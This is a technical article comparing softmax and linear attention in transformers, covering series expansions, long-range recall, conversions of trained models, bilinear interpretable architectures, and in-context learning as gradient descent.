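For a head of size 64, the matrix S_i has 4,096 entries however long the text is, and each new token adds its v kᵀ to that matrix. A softmax head has to keep every earlier key and value, because the exponential of q · k can't be written as a finite sum of products of a function of q and a function of k.

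In the small example, S_i is a single number. It is 0 after x1, 2 after x2 and 4 after x3. The queries are 1, 0 and 1, so the linear head writes 0, 0 and 4 into the first coordinate, while the softmax head writes 0, 0.5 and 0.937. At x2 the query is 0, so the linear head writes nothing and does not need an attention sink.

### What becomes exact and what is lost

If the residual vectors are sums of features, the output of a linear head is an exact sum of terms, one for each combination of a destination feature, a source feature that affects the key, and a source feature that affects the value. In a one-layer attention-only model, the effects of skip-trigrams therefore add, and no source changes the effect of another.

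This also means such a model can't solve the earlier "same" and "opposite" task, no matter how many heads it has, although two softmax heads can.

Many practical versions bring back some competition. They apply a function φ to queries and keys and divide by the total:

A_ij = φ(q_i) · φ(k_j) / Σ_l φ(q_i) · φ(k_l).

If φ has only positive entries, the weights are positive and sum to one, but selection can still be weak. Suppose the product is 6 for one source and 1 for each of 99 others. The first source gets 6/105, or about 0.06, of the weight. A softmax over the same numbers would give it 0.60.

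Other versions change how the model updates S. A forget gate shrinks S at each step, so older tokens count for less. The delta rule replaces S with

S − β (S k − v) kᵀ,

which compares the new value with what S already returns for that key and corrects the difference. If two tokens have the same key, of length 1, and the values 5 and 7, plain linear attention returns 12 for that key, while the delta rule with β = 1 returns 7. The contribution of a source then depends on the keys of later tokens, so the simple sum over triples no longer holds.

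### Softmax attention as a series

Mongaras and Larson (2025), in *On the Expressiveness of Softmax Attention*, connect the two kinds of attention through the Taylor series

exp(s) = 1 + s + s²/2 + s³/6 + ...

The term s gives linear attention. The term with sⁿ gives a similar head whose fixed-size state holds products of n key entries. Softmax attention is thus an infinite sum of such heads, divided by a common total. For the destination x3 in the small example, the first few powers already come close:

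| Highest power kept | Weights on x1, x2, x3 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.667 |
| 1 | 0.143, 0.429, 0.429 | 0.857 |
| 2 | 0.091, 0.455, 0.455 | 0.909 |
| 3 | 0.073, 0.463, 0.463 | 0.927 |
| All | 0.063, 0.468, 0.468 | 0.937 |

(The earlier linear formula for nearly equal scores expands around the mean score instead of zero, so it gives different numbers.)

To see how many terms matter, Mongaras and Larson trained language models with about 300 million parameters that differed only in their attention. The loss fell smoothly as they added powers, and with powers up to 10 it was almost the same as with the softmax. When they started from linear attention with a ReLU or ELU function as φ, adding higher powers lowered the loss, but it stayed above the softmax model's.

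They also replaced the softmax's denominator with the length of the head's output vector, and the loss curve stayed close to that of ordinary attention, including in models with about 2 billion parameters. The denominator is a single number for each head and destination, so it affects the length of the output but not its direction. Making the weights sum to one therefore seems less important than the exponential, which determines how much each source contributes to that direction.

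The higher powers of the score make an ordinary head hard to describe with pairs of features. If a score is a sum over 10,000 pairs, its square has about 50 million distinct products of two pairs. Storing the tenth power as a fixed-size state would take more than 10¹⁹ numbers for a head of size 64, though raising each score to the tenth power directly avoids this.

The result doesn't mean that ten powers could replace the softmax in an existing model. The terms of the exponential series up to the tenth power add up to 98.6% of exp(5), but only 58% of exp(10) and 1% of exp(20). With this shortened series, a source with a score of 20 gets about 400 times the weight of one with a score of 10, instead of about 22,000 times with the full exponential. A model trained with the shortened series from the start can learn scores that suit it. The comparison also uses average loss, which can hide large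 differences on a small share of tokens.

### Recall over long texts

Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, found such a difference. They trained one softmax model and four models with gated or delta-rule linear attention, each with about 340 million parameters, and compared their losses on new text:

| Tokens | Loss of the linear models minus that of the softmax model (nats) |
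|---|---|
| Most tokens | −0.02 to 0.04 |
| Second token of a rare pair that occurred earlier in the text | 0.12 to 0.22 |
| Rare token at least 512 tokens after its first mention, new preceding token | 0.02 to 0.20 |
| Same, but with the same preceding token as before | 0.52 to 0.85 |

The tokens in the second row make up only 1.7% of the text, so they hardly affect the average. The last row describes the task of an induction head. An approximation of the softmax can therefore do well on average and still fail at this task, one of the best-understood things attention heads do.

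The fixed size of S limits how many key-value pairs a linear model can retrieve, but that limit is probably too high to explain the problem. In a synthetic task with random pairs, the number a model could retrieve grew in proportion to the size of its state, at about one pair for every 32 numbers. After training on the task, a single delta-rule layer with the state size of the language models retrieved 3,442 of 4,096 pairs.

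Ordinary training doesn't teach the models to use this capacity. When Lindqvist and Orvieto gave the models a 2,048-token passage twice in a row, the softmax model correctly predicted 95.4% of the repeated tokens and the delta-rule model 56%. With a 4,096-token passage, the delta-rule model's accuracy was close to the 50% it reached without an earlier copy. Fine-tuning on copying raised its accuracy on the repeated tokens to 99.8%, but its accuracy without an earlier copy fell from 49.4% to 22.4%.

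A milder remedy was to repeat some sentences in the training text and give more weight to tokens that benefit from distant context. Doing this in the last fifth of training let the model without a softmax match a softmax model with ordinary training on distant rare pairs, but made it slightly worse at general language modelling. So the softmax isn't necessary for recall over these distances, but it makes exact matching much easier to learn.

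### Converting trained models

A more direct test for ordinary heads is to replace the softmax in a trained model. Zhang, Arora and colleagues (2024) did this in *LoLCATs*. They first froze the original weights and trained only the functions φ, so that each linear head approximated the output of the softmax head it replaced. They then fine-tuned the attention matrices with low-rank updates.

With linear attention alone, Llama 3 8B kept most of its accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning (77.4%, down from 79.9%). Its accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam with four options per question, fell from 66.6% to 24.2%, which is no better than guessing. The imitation error tended to be larger where the softmax weights were concentrated on a few sources, as one would expect if linear attention selects too weakly.

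Zhang and colleagues then kept the softmax for the most recent 64 tokens and used linear attention only for older ones. This raised the MMLU score to 52.8% and restored the average on five other tests. Linear attention seemed able to handle everything except the nearest tokens.

Benfeghoul, Delgado and colleagues (2025), in *Untangling Component Imbalance in Hybrid Linear Attention Conversion Methods*, checked this by switching off one part at a time. For the converted Llama 3.1 8B that the LoLCATs researchers had released, the average accuracy on six tests was:

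| Active parts | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original model | 73.0% |
| Softmax window and linear attention | 71.1% |
| Softmax window only | 71.5% |
| Linear attention only | 34.0% |
| No attention | 33.9% |

The linear part contributed nothing. It had learned almost nothing because training rewarded only the combined output, and the softmax window could produce most of that output by itself. The tests also evidently require little information from more than 64 tokens back, so a high score on them is weak evidence that a replacement for attention works.

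Training the linear part by itself gave better results. In Mistral 7B, before any fine-tuning, it averaged 47%, compared with 34% without attention and 68% for the original. The choice of φ again mattered a lot. Functions built on an exponential reached 46% to 47%, while ReLU and ELU stayed at 35% to 36%, consistent with the experiments of Mongaras and Larson. Benfeghoul and colleagues also found ways to make both parts contribute, for instance by randomly switching off the softmax window during fine-tuning.

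More recent conversions keep the softmax in some layers. In *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right*, Chen, Thai and colleagues (2026) replace one layer at a time, measure how much recall suffers, and keep the softmax in the quarter of layers where it matters most for recall relative to other abilities. In *On-Policy Attention Linearization*, Raje, Nayak and colleagues (2026) tested Chen and Thai's conversion of Qwen3-4B on finding facts hidden in long texts. It found only 58% of them, compared with 99.9% for the original model and less than 1% for two older families of conversions.

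Raje and colleagues brought this score back to 100% with a different training method. They kept the softmax in every fourth layer, or 9 of 36, and trained the converted model on text it generated itself, using the original model to correct each token. This trains the converted model to recover from its own errors, which otherwise build up in the fixed-size states. On mathematics, their two converted models kept 83% and 93% of the original scores.

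Their success is weaker evidence about ordinary heads than the failure of pure linear attention in the LoLCATs experiments. Raje and colleagues retrained all the weights, so the new layers may work differently from the ones they replaced, and the nine remaining softmax layers can still look up any earlier token. The first step of LoLCATs kept the original queries, keys and values, so the imitation errors show directly that linear attention with those functions poorly describes heads that focus on a few tokens.

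### Models built to be read from their weights

Other researchers give up the softmax to make models easier to analyze. Their work began with MLPs, which Elhage and colleagues had left out of their framework because the usual activation functions have no exact description as matrices. Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, proposed to use bilinear layers instead. Such a layer multiplies two linear maps entry by entry:

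D((Lx) ⊙ (Rx)).

Each output is then a quadratic form xᵀ B x, like the score of a token that attends to itself, so only the symmetric part of B matters. In *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) decomposed the B matrices of trained layers into eigenvectors, without running the layers on any data. They found that a few components accounted for much of what the layers did, and that many of these were interpretable.

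In the corresponding form of attention, the weight is the product of two scores:

A_ij = (x_iᵀ W¹_QK x_j)(x_iᵀ W²_QK x_j).

When the attention weight is the product of two query-key scores, multiplying it by the value makes the head a polynomial of degree five. The weight is zero unless both scores are nonzero, so the head can attend only where two conditions both hold, which a softmax head can do approximately. But the weights can be negative, which makes the separate matrices harder to interpret. *Ambitious Mech Interp w/ Tensor-transformers on toy languages*, a project proposal, describes a small model in which some rules of the form "lake ... new → or" appear as a negative attention weight times a negative output. Flipping both signs would not change what the model computes, whereas flipping the sign of the scores in a softmax head would move the attention to other tokens.

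These models predict text fairly well. In *Tensor-transformer variants are surprisingly performant*, Riggs (2026) trained models with about 500 million parameters to the same loss, and the version with bilinear MLPs and attention needed about 4% more data. Riggs estimates that the true difference is between 15% worse and 10% better. The range is wide partly because the bilinear model had more parameters and the comparison ignored differences in speed. At a smaller size, the bilinear versions did much worse. Riggs also compared only average loss, which doesn't show whether these models recall distant tokens as well as softmax models do.

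In *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) use the polynomial form to compare whole models from their weights. Their measure resembles a cosine similarity between the models' coefficients, and it equals 1 exactly when the two models compute the same function up to a positive factor. They tested it on an image classifier trained to label any digit with a small black diamond as a 9. The change was barely visible in the model's outputs on ordinary images but clear in its weights, especially those for the digit 9.

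Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues also followed a two-layer language model with bilinear attention through training. Their measure showed several sharp changes, while comparing outputs separated only the earliest versions of the model from the rest. No measure of this kind exists for softmax attention, and they acknowledge that they have mostly detected changes rather than identified the parts responsible. An exact formula can still be too long to understand, since two attention layers of degree five together form a polynomial of degree 25.

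### In-context learning as gradient descent

Linear attention also has its own theory of in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. Suppose the prompt contains inputs a_j with answers y_j, and the model has to predict the answer for a new input a. A linear predictor w · a that starts at w = 0 and takes one step of gradient descent on the squared error, with step size η, gives

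η Σ_j y_j (a_j · a).

This is exactly a linear attention head with keys a_j, values η y_j and query a. Von Oswald and co-authors made this connection in 2023.

The gradient-step construction doesn't carry over directly to the softmax. Suppose the prompt gives the examples 1 → 2 and 2 → 4 and asks for the answer to 3. With η = 1/5, the linear head gives (2 · 1 + 4 · 2) · 3 / 5 = 6, which is correct. A softmax head with the scores 3 and 6 gives 3.91, and no choice of scores could take it above 4, because it averages the answers in the prompt. Two softmax heads can come closer if their scores are small and opposite and one head's output is subtracted from the other's. The constant terms of their series expansions then cancel, and the remaining linear terms approximate the gradient step if the keys average to zero.

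So a softmax model could learn from examples in this way, but the algebra doesn't show that trained language models do. The delta rule gives a reason to doubt that gradient descent is the whole explanation. Its update, S − β(Sk − v)kᵀ, is a step of gradient descent on the squared error ½|Sk − v|², so every delta-rule layer performs gradient descent on the text by construction. Yet after ordinary training, Lindqvist and Orvieto's delta-rule model was far worse than the softmax model at copying a passage it had just processed.
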